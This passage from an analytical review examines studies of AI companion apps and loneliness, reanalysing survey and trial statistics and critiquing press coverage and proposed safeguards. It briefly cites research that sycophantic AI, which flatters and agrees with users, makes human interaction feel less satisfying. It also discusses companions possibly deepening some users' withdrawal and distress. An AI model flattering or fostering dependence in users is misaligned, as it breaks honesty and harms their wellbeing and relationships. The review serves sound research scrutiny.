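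People may not admit, or even notice, how much company they get from an app they opened for fun. But Character.AI is also used for making up stories, and it isn't always clear from a chat summary whether the troubles are the user's or a character's. The supplement to the published version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), gives an example of "emotional and social support" in which the user wants the strength to "carry on their legacy" in an ongoing conflict. That user could easily be playing a character in a fantasy story. The 80% figure is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of how often people sought support for themselves.

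The researchers measured well-being with six statements, each rated from 1 to 7, about life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. They analysed the average of all six ratings, so a low average doesn't necessarily mean that someone was lonely.

People who mainly wanted companionship scored 0.48 lower on well-being than others who used the app as intensively. The units appear to be points on the seven-point scale, since the baseline in the same model is 4.57. Being single was associated with a difference of almost the same size, 0.47. Well-being was also lower among people who described their chatbot in companionship terms, and among donors whose chats contained more companionship.

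Some of this gap probably comes from having fewer close friends and relatives. The companionship gap falls from 0.48 to 0.22 in a model that includes the number of people users could talk to about private matters. That model also leaves out how intensively people used the app, so the number of close ties may not account for the whole drop.

### Heavy use and self-disclosure

Zhang and colleagues write that the link between companionship and low well-being was stronger among heavier users. This is easy to misread as meaning that people who seek companionship feel worse the more they use the app. The published coefficients show something else. Among users with other motives, each additional unit of intensity went with a well-being score 0.30 higher. For companionship users, the model adds −0.31 to that slope:

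$$0.30 - 0.31 = -0.01$$

Heavy and light companionship users felt about equally well. The gap between companionship users and other users grew with heavier use because, among the other users, heavy users reported feeling better than light users.

The intensity scale may partly explain why those heavy users looked content. It includes time spent and the number of chatbots people confided in, but also whether they were proud to tell others about their chatbots. Someone who is cheerful and unembarrassed about using chatbots will score higher on both intensity and well-being.

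The results for self-disclosure are more worrying. The researchers asked people how comfortable they were sharing personal thoughts, feelings and experiences with chatbots. Among users with other motives, each additional unit of openness was associated with slightly higher well-being, by 0.08. Among companionship users, the slope was −0.30 (0.08 − 0.38), so those who opened up most reported lower well-being.

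Where users revealed the most in their chats, 61% of the content concerned emotional distress, 18% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% drugs or alcohol. One user recalled being called "bad" by foster parents and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". Someone with that much to disclose would be unlikely to report high well-being. The survey can't show whether confiding in a chatbot made people worse or whether people in trouble had more to confide, and the researchers acknowledge both possibilities.

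Both findings also depend on how the researchers identified companionship users. The findings appear when people are grouped by their stated main reason for using a chatbot, which was companionship for only about 133 participants, but not when they are grouped by how they describe their chatbots, which puts about half the sample in the companionship group. People who openly say they want companionship may really be different, but the findings need to be replicated because they rely on a small group and one way of classifying users.

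### The same users a year later

The Stanford team followed up with its participants in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after about a year. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and they later used chatbots more for companionship and disclosed more. Of the 439, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using the app.

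The researchers conclude that continued social use is associated with lower well-being, and that this is "mainly explained" by spending less time with other people in person. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the claim that companions reduce people's contact with others, but the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests.

People whose use was one standard deviation more intense at the second survey spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. One standard deviation more time with others went with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying these gives the part of the link that runs through time with people:

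$$-0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02$$

The total link is about −0.08, and time with people doesn't explain −0.06 of it, so time with people accounts for less than a third. The shares are similar for companionship use and self-disclosure. Zhang and colleagues may have written "mainly explained" because the remaining link is no longer statistically significant, but it is still larger than the part that time with people explains.

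The timing of the questions is a bigger problem. The second survey measured current chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, and the first survey hadn't asked about time with people. Nobody can tell from these answers whether users saw less of their friends after growing attached to a chatbot or had few friends from the start.

The intensity of people's chatbot use in the first survey had no significant direct link with their well-being a year later. When the team replaced later use with mixtures of earlier and later use, the link with well-being weakened as earlier use got more weight. This would fit people using chatbots more while they were unhappy. It would also fit a harmful effect that fades within months, which a survey every four months could detect and a yearly one could miss.

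Most original participants didn't return, largely because they had left Prolific. Those who came back had been less happy and had used chatbots less intensively at the start. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 among everyone in the first survey and 4.41 among those who returned, but the two groups differ too much to treat this as a decline.

### How much of ChatGPT use is emotional

Character.AI users chose an app for talking to characters, whereas emotional conversations are rare among ChatGPT users. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, compared with 24% for writing and 29% for practical guidance.

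In 2025 Jason Phang and his colleagues at OpenAI published an analysis of emotional use of the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* describes both this analysis and its companion study, a trial that Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. To protect users' privacy, OpenAI used software to search more than three million conversations for signs of emotional engagement. The researchers also surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and very heavy users were more likely to report signs of dependence on ChatGPT.

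When emotional use is this concentrated, an average over all users could easily hide serious harm to a few. The Aalto study's averages have the same problem. OpenAI could follow its most emotionally engaged users over time far more easily than outside researchers can. For now, it is unclear whether heavy use leads to dependence or the reverse.

### One-time surveys

Most surveys have questioned people only once, so they can show how users differ from non-users but can't separate cause from effect. Latikka, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,663 adults in six European countries in autumn 2023 for *Individual and well-being factors associated with social chatbot usage*. The share who used a chatbot as a friend ranged from 9% in Ireland to 18% in Italy. Users were younger than non-users and reported more psychological distress in all six countries.

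Companion users were also lonelier in France, Germany, Italy and Poland, but not measurably so in Finland or Ireland. The Irish sample contained only about 51 users, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference there. The Finnish sample had about 134, more than the German one, so sample size is a less convincing explanation for Finland.

Dolan (2025), in *Scientists observe “striking” link between social AI chatbots and psychological distress*, adds that users in every country saw friends, relatives and colleagues face to face about as often as other people did. This may be compatible with the Stanford follow-up, where heavier use went with less time in company, because the studies made different comparisons. The European researchers compared how often users and non-users met people, while the Stanford team compared how many hours per day heavier and lighter users spent in company.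 Social life may therefore be related to how much people use a chatbot friend, even if it is unrelated to whether they have tried one.

A much larger Gallup survey in November 2026 questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22. According to Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) adds that 33% of respondents had an AI companion and about 93% had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if all of the roughly 7% without such a friendship had an AI companion, about 26% of respondents, or nearly four in five companion users, would have had both.

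In 2024 Bethanie Maples and her colleagues at Stanford published a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. The students were lonelier than typical students, though they felt well supported by other people. Thirty of them, about 3%, said Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide.

These 30 accounts are worth taking seriously, although the survey, like the Aalto interviews, left out people who had quit the app. The Aalto team's finding that signs of suicidal thinking rose among Replika users doesn't contradict them. An app could help some people through a crisis and still harm others enough to make the average worse.

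The MIT survey of 404 regular companion users also points to differences between people. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes could explain about half of the variation in users' loneliness. How much people used their companion did not directly predict it, but neuroticism, the size of their social network and problematic use did. Heavy use could still make people lonelier by leading to problematic use. A model that includes problematic use would then attribute the harm to that and show no direct effect of heavy use.

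### People with many friends and people with few

If Renwen Zhang and her co-authors are right about companions and social inequality, using AI for companionship should be linked to lower well-being mainly among people with few close ties. The Stanford team's first survey provides a rough test of this prediction.

Zhang and colleagues found no sign of such a difference. Companionship users had lower well-being whether they had many close friends and relatives or few. The estimate is very slightly in the direction expected from the inequality argument (0.07), but chance could easily produce it (p = 0.51), and the data fit a model with no difference about 6.5 times better. A one-time survey can show that the gap in well-being was about the same in both groups, but not that companions affect both equally.

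The pattern was different for intensity of use, whatever people's motives. The published coefficients are 0.25 for intensity, 0.51 for the size of a person's network and −0.11 for the two combined. If "few" and "light" mean one standard deviation below average, and "many" and "heavy" one above, the model predicts these differences in well-being from the average user:

| | Light chatbot use | Heavy chatbot use |
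| --- | --- | --- |
| Few close ties | −0.87 | −0.15 |
| Many close ties | +0.37 | +0.65 |

Heavy users report higher well-being than light users, by 0.72 among people with few close ties and by 0.28 among people with more. These numbers fit two interpretations equally well. Chatbots may help isolated people most, or, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefit of having friends, which is 1.24 among light users and 0.80 among heavy users.

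Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense use among people with smaller networks was associated with poor well-being, but this doesn't fit the paper's results. These users scored below average, but isolated people who used chatbots lightly scored much lower. The headline also refers to loneliness, while the paper analyzes a combined well-being score.

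Isolated people could still suffer more harm as a group, even if companionship use is equally harmful to everyone who takes it up, because a larger share of them turn to chatbots for company. About 12% of all participants gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. The share fell by roughly three percentage points for each standard deviation increase in close ties, which implies about 15% among people with small networks and 9% among people with large ones. Single people were slightly less likely than people in relationships to want companionship from a chatbot, so relationship status is a poor predictor of who is at risk.

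On current evidence, the people most at risk are those who use chatbots mainly for companionship and share their most painful secrets with them, though these users may have been doing badly before they started. Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people. A general survey includes few such people, and the loneliest may be among the least likely to keep answering for a year.

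## Randomised experiments on chatbots and loneliness

The surveys can't fully separate the effect of chatbots on loneliness from the effect of loneliness on chatbot use. Randomised experiments can, and in several of them, talking to a friendly chatbot made people feel less lonely for a short time. They provide much less evidence that the relief lasts. No trial has shown that using a companion makes people lonelier, but most have run for a month or less, which may be too short for such an effect to appear.

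### Relief right after a chat

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) recruited 601 online workers in April 2023 and gave each of them one of five 15-minute activities. Some talked to a chatbot called Jessie, which ran on a version of GPT-3 instructed to be creative and very talkative. Others talked to another participant, talked to Jessie while believing it was a person, watched YouTube, or sat and did nothing. Before and after, everyone answered the three short UCLA questions about how they felt at that moment, on a 100-point scale.

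| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | −7.1 |
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | −6.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | −9.9 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | +4.9 |

The researchers conclude that the chatbot relieved loneliness "on par only with interacting with another person". The two averages are very close, but the groups were small. A rough calculation from the published test statistics suggests that the true difference could be anything from about 6 points in the chatbot's favour to 7 points in the person's. The chatbot's advantage over YouTube is also uncertain. The paper reports a significant fall in loneliness for the chatbot and a non-significant one for YouTube, but the two falls differ by only 3.7 points, which could easily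 be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12 by the same rough method). The evidence that the chatbot worked better than doing nothing is much stronger.

The other person in this experiment was a stranger doing the same paid task, so the result is little evidence of how a chatbot compares with a friend. The researchers excluded about half the recruits for failing a comprehension question, though the results held with these recruits included.

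Two later experiments make the basic finding much more convincing. In one, 1,381 people were randomly assigned to spend 15 minutes with one of three chatbots. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion, by 2.1 with a formal general assistant, and not at all with a bot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. All three ran on GPT-4, so the companion's manner evidently mattered. People also felt far more "heard" by the companion than by the assistant (71 against 25 out of 100), which the researchers think explains most of the difference. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't randomise how heard people felt, so the evidence for this explanation is correlational.

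Participants who are asked how lonely they are before and after talking to a friendly chatbot can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. In the other experiment, De Freitas and colleagues therefore asked 713 people about loneliness only after the chat. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among those who had talked to the companion and 36.9 among those who had used the limited bot (Cohen's d = 0.40). Frustration with the limited bot probably doesn't explain the gap, because loneliness had barely changed among the people who used it in the three-chatbot experiment. According to the abstract of the published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), distraction and self-disclosure alone don't explain the benefit either.

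### Whether the relief lasts

In April 2024, the same team had people talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week. The software now stored summaries of what each person had said, so Jessie could refer back to them. The chatbot group answered the three UCLA questions before and after every session, while a control group answered them once a day and did nothing else. In the chatbot group, 314 people completed the seven days, as did 362 in the control group.

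Loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after. The drop was largest on the first day but remained significant on every later day, so the relief didn't depend only on novelty.

The ratings before each session better show whether the relief lasted, because most of a day had usually passed since the previous chat. If it had lasted, chatbot users should have begun their sessions less lonely than the control group, who never talked to Jessie, but they were apparently about as lonely. In the paper's regression, the control group's loneliness ratings were about 5 points higher than the chatbot users' after-session ratings, and the users' own before-session ratings were 5.9 points higher than their after-session ratings.

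Loneliness also declined over the week in both groups, by about 1.4 points a day in the control group. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily questions may have felt like someone checking in. Without a control group, this decline would have looked like an effect of the chatbot.

The researchers later described the result more cautiously, in wording that fits the data better. In their 2024 abstract, they wrote that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". In the published abstract, they refer instead to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", and a passage quoted by Stanford Social Innovation Review also limits the claim to "momentary feelings of loneliness".

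Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and their colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested for a lasting effect more directly. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student, some texted a supportive chatbot named Sam, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Everyone completed the UCLA scale before the study and on day 15.

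Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and by about 2% among those who texted Sam or kept the journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but this short-term benefit had not led to a larger drop in loneliness by the end of the two weeks.

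Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of sympathetic replies can't explain its failure. Li thinks students also needed the chance to care for someone, and they did express less empathy towards Sam than towards a fellow student. A more practical explanation is that a classmate can become a friend. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that a third of the participants paired with another student exchanged contact details at the end. These pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory before texting, which may have given them an advantage over Sam.

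None of this affects the comparison between Sam and the journal, which is more relevant to whether chatbots reduce loneliness at all. But with roughly 100 students in each group, the trial could have missed a small benefit. Most participants weren't very lonely to begin with, and Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model well behind current ones. Dunn says companions might still help people with fewer chances to meet others, such as isolated older adults.

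Both trials used chatbots that the researchers had built, but Guingrich and Graziano (2025) used Replika itself in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants completed the full 20-question UCLA scale four times. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in a broader measure of social health.

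People largely did what the researchers asked, completing their task on 6.6 days a week and uploading screenshots to prove it. The main weakness is the sample size, since only 155 people finished. A standard approximation for the number needed in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations, is

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

Guingrich and Graziano's trial had 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, so it could reliably detect only a difference of about d = 0.45 or larger. The Aalto team's loneliness results correspond to a d between 0.1 and 0.2. To detect an effect of 0.15, the trial would have needed about 700 people in each group. Its result makes a large effect from three weeks of light use unlikely, but is compatible with either a small benefit or a small harm.

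One difference was that, on days 7 and 14, Replika users expressed more desire for company, support and someone to talk to than the word-game players did, at about 1.9 compared with 1.5 on a five-point scale. This does not fit the idea that companions satisfy people's desire for company and so lead them to seek less of it. But the difference had disappeared by day 21, and the researchers compared several measures at several times, so it may have been due to chance.

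The trial also gives a reason to be cautious about users' own accounts. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships and social interactions (a correlation of 0.71 on day 21). But how humanlike they found it was not significantly linked to their scores for social health. Perhaps the scale missed real improvements, or perhaps people who liked their Replika overestimated how much it had helped.

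In a longer study described by PsyPost, people who used Replika were less lonely than a control group after one, three and five months, although the two groups had started at similar levels. The comparison was fairly demanding, because the control group had access to counselling and mental health events, and the researchers encouraged teachers to pay attention to participants' psychological needs. The result is stronger evidence if participants were randomly assigned to use Replika. If individuals or whole classes chose for themselves, the groups could have differed in ways that their starting scores didn't measure.

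Pooling trials could overcome the problem of small samples, but only if enough of them measured the same outcome. In a pooled analysis of randomised trials with teenagers and young adults, AI chatbots reduced mental distress by about 0.35 standard deviations. This is encouraging for chatbots as mental health support, but it doesn't show whether Replika affects loneliness, because people can become less depressed without becoming less lonely, and a programme that teaches coping skills works differently from an app that offers friendship.

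### Assigned use and chosen use

In a larger trial, Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen). People often cite the trial as evidence that chatbots increase loneliness, but its random assignment doesn't test that claim because all participants were asked to use ChatGPT.

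The trial had no group that didn't use a chatbot, so it can only compare kinds of chatbot use. Average loneliness, measured with eight questions on a scale from 1 to 4, fell slightly over the four weeks. The researchers point out that the season or the holidays could have caused this.

In the October 2025 revision of the paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant differences between the assigned conditions. Whichever condition they were in, people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, socialised less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

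The researchers randomly assigned who got the engaging voice, but participants chose how long to talk, so only the comparison between conditions is randomised. A man who fell out with his closest friend in the second week might talk to ChatGPT for longer and end the month lonelier, even if the conversations had helped him.

The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes part of this problem. But the adjustment can't account for loneliness that starts during the study, such as after a quarrel in week two. It also accounts imperfectly for earlier loneliness, because eight answers on one day are a noisy measure of how lonely someone usually is. Folk and Dunn's survey found that loneliness predicted later chatbot use, which makes this kind of reverse causation quite likely.

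The paper's first version, from March 2025, reported that people given either voice were slightly less lonely than people given text, and that people given personal topics were slightly lonelier than people who chose their own. These estimates came from models that also adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot, and that adjustment can create a difference where none exists.

Participants used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day on average and text for 4.4. Someone who typed for five minutes a day was therefore keener than most text users, while someone who talked for five minutes was less keen than most users of the engaging voice. If keener people tend to be lonelier, comparing people with equal minutes will make text look worse. The same reasoning fits the result for personal topics, because people with those topics also used the chatbot less on average than people who could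 choose any topic. It doesn't explain why people with personal topics were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, but it is a good reason to prefer the revised conclusion.

Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, barely above the required minimum, and most had never used a companion app. Even with perfect randomisation, a study of such light use would reveal little about people who talk to a companion every night.

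### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues instead tested what changes when regular users stop. Their 625 participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned each person a break of either one day or 14 days. During the break, a browser extension blocked 36 websites and checked the person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

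Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the long-abstention group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). Two weeks after people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16. Both effects are small. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.10 means a random person from the long-abstention group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53% of the time.

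People in the long-abstention group also met others in person more often and felt more supported. In daily reports, they interacted with more people than the one-day group, and this gap grew over time. Their time spent socialising wasn't significantly higher averaged over the whole period, but it rose steadily relative to the one-day group's. An effect that builds over two weeks looks more like a gradual change of habits than a burst of enthusiasm on the first day.

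Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and some may have expected to become more sociable. Those who complied for 14 days also earned an $80 bonus, compared with about $6 for one day. But their emotional state did not improve, as it should have if the money had simply cheered them up.

Uneven dropout is another possible problem. About 86% of the long-abstention group completed the final survey of the main study, but only 74% of the one-day group did. If the people who left the one-day group had been recovering from loneliness, their absence would make the group look worse than it was. But to explain the whole effect, the extra people who left would have had to be doing about three-quarters of a standard deviation better than those who stayed. That seems unlikely, and the researchers got similar results when they reweighted the data for dropout.

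The trial is only indirect evidence about AI companions because its participants used AI mainly for tasks. A fifth of them had never used AI socially, and 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

The effect was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but it didn't depend on how many minutes a day they used ChatGPT. This could mean that the social harms of AI build up slowly as it becomes part of people's routines. It could also mean that early adopters differ from newer users in some other way, since account age wasn't randomised.

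Abstention did not significantly improve broader psychological wellbeing. Zhao and colleagues note that longitudinal studies by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues and by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues also found limited evidence of changes in wellbeing over similar periods. However, the title of the Ibrahim paper states that sycophantic AI, which flatters and agrees with its users, "makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time". This is relevant to the Aalto team's account of withdrawal because it is close to Talayeh Aledavood's idea that companions raise the perceived cost of human relationships. It also suggests that such a change could begin before any effect on general wellbeing is visible.

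### Could researchers randomise companion use?

Short trials with willing adults are clearly possible, so Yuan and colleagues' statement that random assignment is "neither practical nor ethical" is too strong as a general rule. Guingrich and Graziano assigned people to use Replika with the approval of Princeton University's ethics board, and 85% of their participants stayed to the end. De Freitas and colleagues got hundreds of people to talk to a companion every day for a week.

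The statement is more reasonable for the kind of use the Aalto team studied. Researchers who assign someone to open an app for ten minutes a day can't also make that person fall in love with it. People who join a trial for money may never become as attached as P9, the interviewee who said Replika was enough for her. It would also be hard to justify assigning a severely lonely person to a year of intensive use when the researchers suspect it could increase suicidal thinking.

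An encouragement design avoids some of these problems. Researchers would offer a free Replika subscription to a random half of a large group, let everyone decide whether to use the app, and then calculate

$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{difference in average loneliness}}{\text{difference in share using Replika}}$$

If 35% of people who got the offer used Replika, compared with 5% of those who didn't, and the first group ended up 0.03 standard deviations lonelier, the estimated effect of using Replika would be 0.03 / 0.30, or 0.10 standard deviations. This estimate would apply to the people who used Replika because of the offer, and it assumes that the offer affected loneliness only through use of the app. Nobody would have to use a companion against their wishes.

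The drawback is that reliably detecting a difference of 0.03 would take about 18,000 people in each group, by the approximation above. That is too many for most university teams but not for Luka, which has millions of registered users. The company could also randomly vary how often the app starts a conversation, or whether it suggests calling a friend, and measure loneliness some months later.

Researchers could also randomly assign existing users to take a break from their companion, provided they screened them for suicidal thoughts, offered support and let anyone return whenever they wanted. People who agreed to take part would probably be less attached than average, so the trial might miss those for whom the answer matters most. It would still provide better evidence of cause than another comparison of people who chose for themselves whether to use a companion.

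### How short-term relief could coexist with long-term harm

Aalto University presents companions as comforting in the short term but possibly harmful in the long term. These claims don't conflict, because a person's loneliness after a chat depends both on how lonely they were before it and on how much it helped. Suppose that each session lowers loneliness by $r$ points for a few hours, while the habit of using the app changes the person's usual level by $h$ points a day, perhaps because they see their friends less. Starting from a level of $B_0$, their loneliness on day $t$ is

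$$\text{before the session: } B_0 + ht \qquad \text{after the session: } B_0 + ht - r$$

Let $r$ be 6 points, close to the average in the week-long study, and let $h$ be an invented 0.05. After a week, the user's usual level of loneliness has risen by 0.35 points, too little to notice. After a year, it has risen by 18. Each session still brings 6 points of relief, so the user can truthfully say the app always makes them feel better, even though they are now lonelier after a chat than they used to be before one.

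We can't infer $h$ from evidence about $r$, and $h$ could just as well be zero or negative. For example, if a companion gives someone the confidence to make friends, their usual loneliness will fall, and each session may still provide the same relief.

The trials so far have measured $r$ well and $h$ poorly. In the week-long study, the groups had to differ by about 4.5 points for the difference to be significant on any one day, and an $h$ of 0.05 would produce less than a tenth of that in a week. The trials by Li's team and by Guingrich and Graziano ran for two and three weeks, with fewer people. Zhao and colleagues studied people with established habits, a better way to find effects that take months to develop, but they studied the wrong habit for this purpose.

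A longer trial would help much more than a larger one. After four weeks, an $h$ of 0.05 would produce a gap of 1.4 points, or about 0.05 standard deviations, and a trial would need roughly 7,000 people in each group to detect it reliably. After a year the gap would be about 0.6 standard deviations, and 40 or 50 people in each group would be enough if they all stayed. It would be hard to get them to stay and to keep using or avoiding a companion as assigned. A fifth of the ChatGPT trial's participants dropped out during its two weeks.

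## How the study was reported and what its authors recommend

No trial has run long enough to show whether AI companions make people lonelier over a year, but some accounts of the Aalto study treat the question as settled. The claim was slightly stronger in the press release than in the paper, and slightly stronger again in the coverage.

### From the paper to the press release

In their abstract, Yuan and colleagues report increases in "language about loneliness, depression, and suicidal ideation". This wording is accurate because they measured what people wrote, not how they felt. They also call their work "causal inference-based". Causal inference is a family of methods for estimating effects, including the matching and difference-in-differences they used. Near the end of the paper, however, they say they do not claim "true causality".

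In its press release, Aalto University calls the study "one of the first causal, long-term examinations" of how companions affect mental health. By writing "causal" rather than "causal inference", the university turns a description of the method into a claim about the result. Earlier in the release, however, it says only that companion use "coincided with" increased signs of distress, which is more cautious than much of the paper.

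The release also overstates what the statistics ruled out. In the paper, the researchers say they can separate the effects of companions from those of other chatbots, voice assistants and ordinary Reddit use. In the release, that list becomes "other factors", which a reader would take to include losing a job or a partner.

The biggest change is to the claim about withdrawal from other people. Talayeh Aledavood's statement that "Over time, people stop reaching out" leaves out the paper's "in some cases". The claim comes from the 18 interviews, and mostly from one woman, P9. But Aledavood's sentence comes right after a paragraph about large-scale Reddit data, so readers could easily think the team had watched nearly 2,000 people lose touch with their friends.

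Aledavood is far less certain at the end of the release, where she says "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us". A journalist could fairly quote either sentence, though the first is more newsworthy.

### What later accounts added

In *AI Friends*, a summary of his Forbes article, Koetsier keeps some of the caution, writing that companions "may actually make loneliness worse over time". But he repeats "People stop reaching out" without quotation marks or Aledavood's name, so one researcher's interpretation reads like a finding.

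GMT8 Press' *New Research* (2026) includes the researchers' warning that companions are not simply good or bad. It also calls the work a "two-year study" and lists anxiety first among the signs of distress that increased. Neither the paper's abstract nor the press release mentions anxiety, which was the weakest of the five distress results.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, lists the study in its AI incident monitor under the headline *Study Links Prolonged Use of AI Chatbot Replika to Increased Anxiety*. AI software wrote the entry and classed the study as an "AI Incident", on the grounds that the harm was "realized (not just potential)" and "directly linked" to the use of Replika. The explanation refers to "the article", so the software was probably judging a news story and not the paper.

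The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view. The entry could still mislead people who use the monitor to count incidents, because they would count a disputed difference between group averages as a confirmed harm.

forumNordic's *AI Companions* goes further than the other accounts. It describes the evidence as "genuinely causal" and the effects on vulnerable people as "real, measurable, and lasting". The study can't show that the effects last, since it did not report whether the gap grew or shrank over the year. The article correctly gives the increase in suicidal language as 28% to 52%, but doesn't mention how rare such posts are.

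It also presents two quotations from one interview participant, identified in the paper as P9, as coming from two people. In one, she says Replika was enough for her. In the other, she describes how she kept trying to reconnect with people and ended up alone in bed, chatting. The error doubles the number of people quoted as evidence of withdrawal.

forumNordic goes on to argue that safeguards must not remain voluntary, and that health authorities should screen people for social withdrawal related to AI. These are its own recommendations. Yuan and colleagues warn against using their results to justify "stigmatizing narratives, restrictive policy responses, or punitive moderation practices". They also say that nobody should treat signs of loneliness or grief as typical of everyone who uses a companion.

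The researchers want policymakers to help work out how apps should respond to a crisis, so they aren't against all regulation. But average differences between groups of Reddit users are a poor basis for deciding which individuals need screening. The press release leaves out the warning about stigma and policy but includes Aledavood's comparison with the mistakes society made by "unquestioningly embracing social media". forumNordic quotes that comparison to support its call for rules.

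Replika's maker, Luka, does not appear to have responded publicly to the study. According to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, told The Verge that Replika's companions can make people happier, but she said this before the study came out.

### Proposed changes to companion apps

Yuan and colleagues suggest several ways to make companions safer but did not build or test any of them. No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested these suggestions in a companion app, though some related evidence suggests where they might help or backfire.

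The researchers suggest that an app could pause a conversation after a certain time or number of messages. It could also track each person's use and prompt them to take breaks more often if their use escalates.

The closest test is the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely after two weeks without AI assistants. Some said they had turned their attention to other people. A ten-minute pause gives someone far less opportunity to do this, and they may spend it waiting for the app to come back. They could also switch to another app. Of the 18 people the Aalto team interviewed, 16 listed more than one companion, and one listed seven.

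Prompting people more often as their use rises could also interrupt them when they most want company. In Folk and Dunn's survey, people who felt lonelier went on to use chatbots more, so a sudden increase may mean that someone is having a terrible week.

Some users may also feel rejected by a pause. Boles reports that people grieved when updates changed their companions' personalities. Those changes were much more serious than a short break, so that grief is weak evidence that pauses would hurt anyone, but it is a good reason to warn users in advance and let them choose the limits.

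During a pause, the app might prompt users towards other people by suggesting a walk, a call to a friend or a sociable hobby. The interviews give reason to doubt this idea, although the researchers don't make the connection. One man, P10, said his chatbot had told him to look for more people, "but then there was no one with me". P9 had already tried and failed to put people first, so she would have learned nothing new from a reminder.

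Another participant, P4, had a friend with whom conversations kept fizzling out. He rehearsed what he wanted to say with a character who resembled her, and found that this helped him organize his thoughts. An app that offered to help someone prepare for a phone call might therefore do more good than one that only suggested making it. This would be easy to test by randomly giving users one version or the other and asking a week later whether they had made the call.

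**Check-ins on emotional reliance.** An app could occasionally ask users how their companion fits into the rest of their social life, or show them a chart of how their reliance on it has changed. It is hard to decide how much reliance is too much.

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers found that these bonds can mean a great deal to people, but that the studies do not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. An app has no sound basis for telling users they are dependent on a companion if researchers can't yet agree on what such dependence is.

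Simple questions may be more useful than a score. An app could ask users whether they see their friends less than they did a month ago, and let them decide whether that is a problem. Someone other than the company should probably choose the questions, because a business that sells subscriptions has little reason to persuade its heaviest users that they use the product too much.

The researchers want companions to detect early signs of distress, such as growing negativity or withdrawal, and to respond more gently and slowly. When automated support is not enough, the companion should direct the user to outside help or encourage contact with other people.

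Yuan and colleagues point out that software like the classifiers in their study would miss distress in some users and wrongly flag others. How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the app does next. Showing a hotline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, but sending the police to their home could frighten them and might stop them from confiding in anyone again. Too weak a response is also risky, because users may wrongly believe that someone with clinical training is watching over them. The researchers therefore recommend narrow crisis procedures that users can read about in advance.

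The researchers' proposals for charts of emotional reliance and early detection of distress also conflict with their advice on privacy. They recommend end-to-end encryption, which normally prevents a company from reading its users' messages, but both proposals require software to analyse intimate conversations, sometimes over months. Some of this analysis could run on the user's own phone, but the researchers don't discuss how. P4 said he "didn't want anything traceable".

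### What companion laws require

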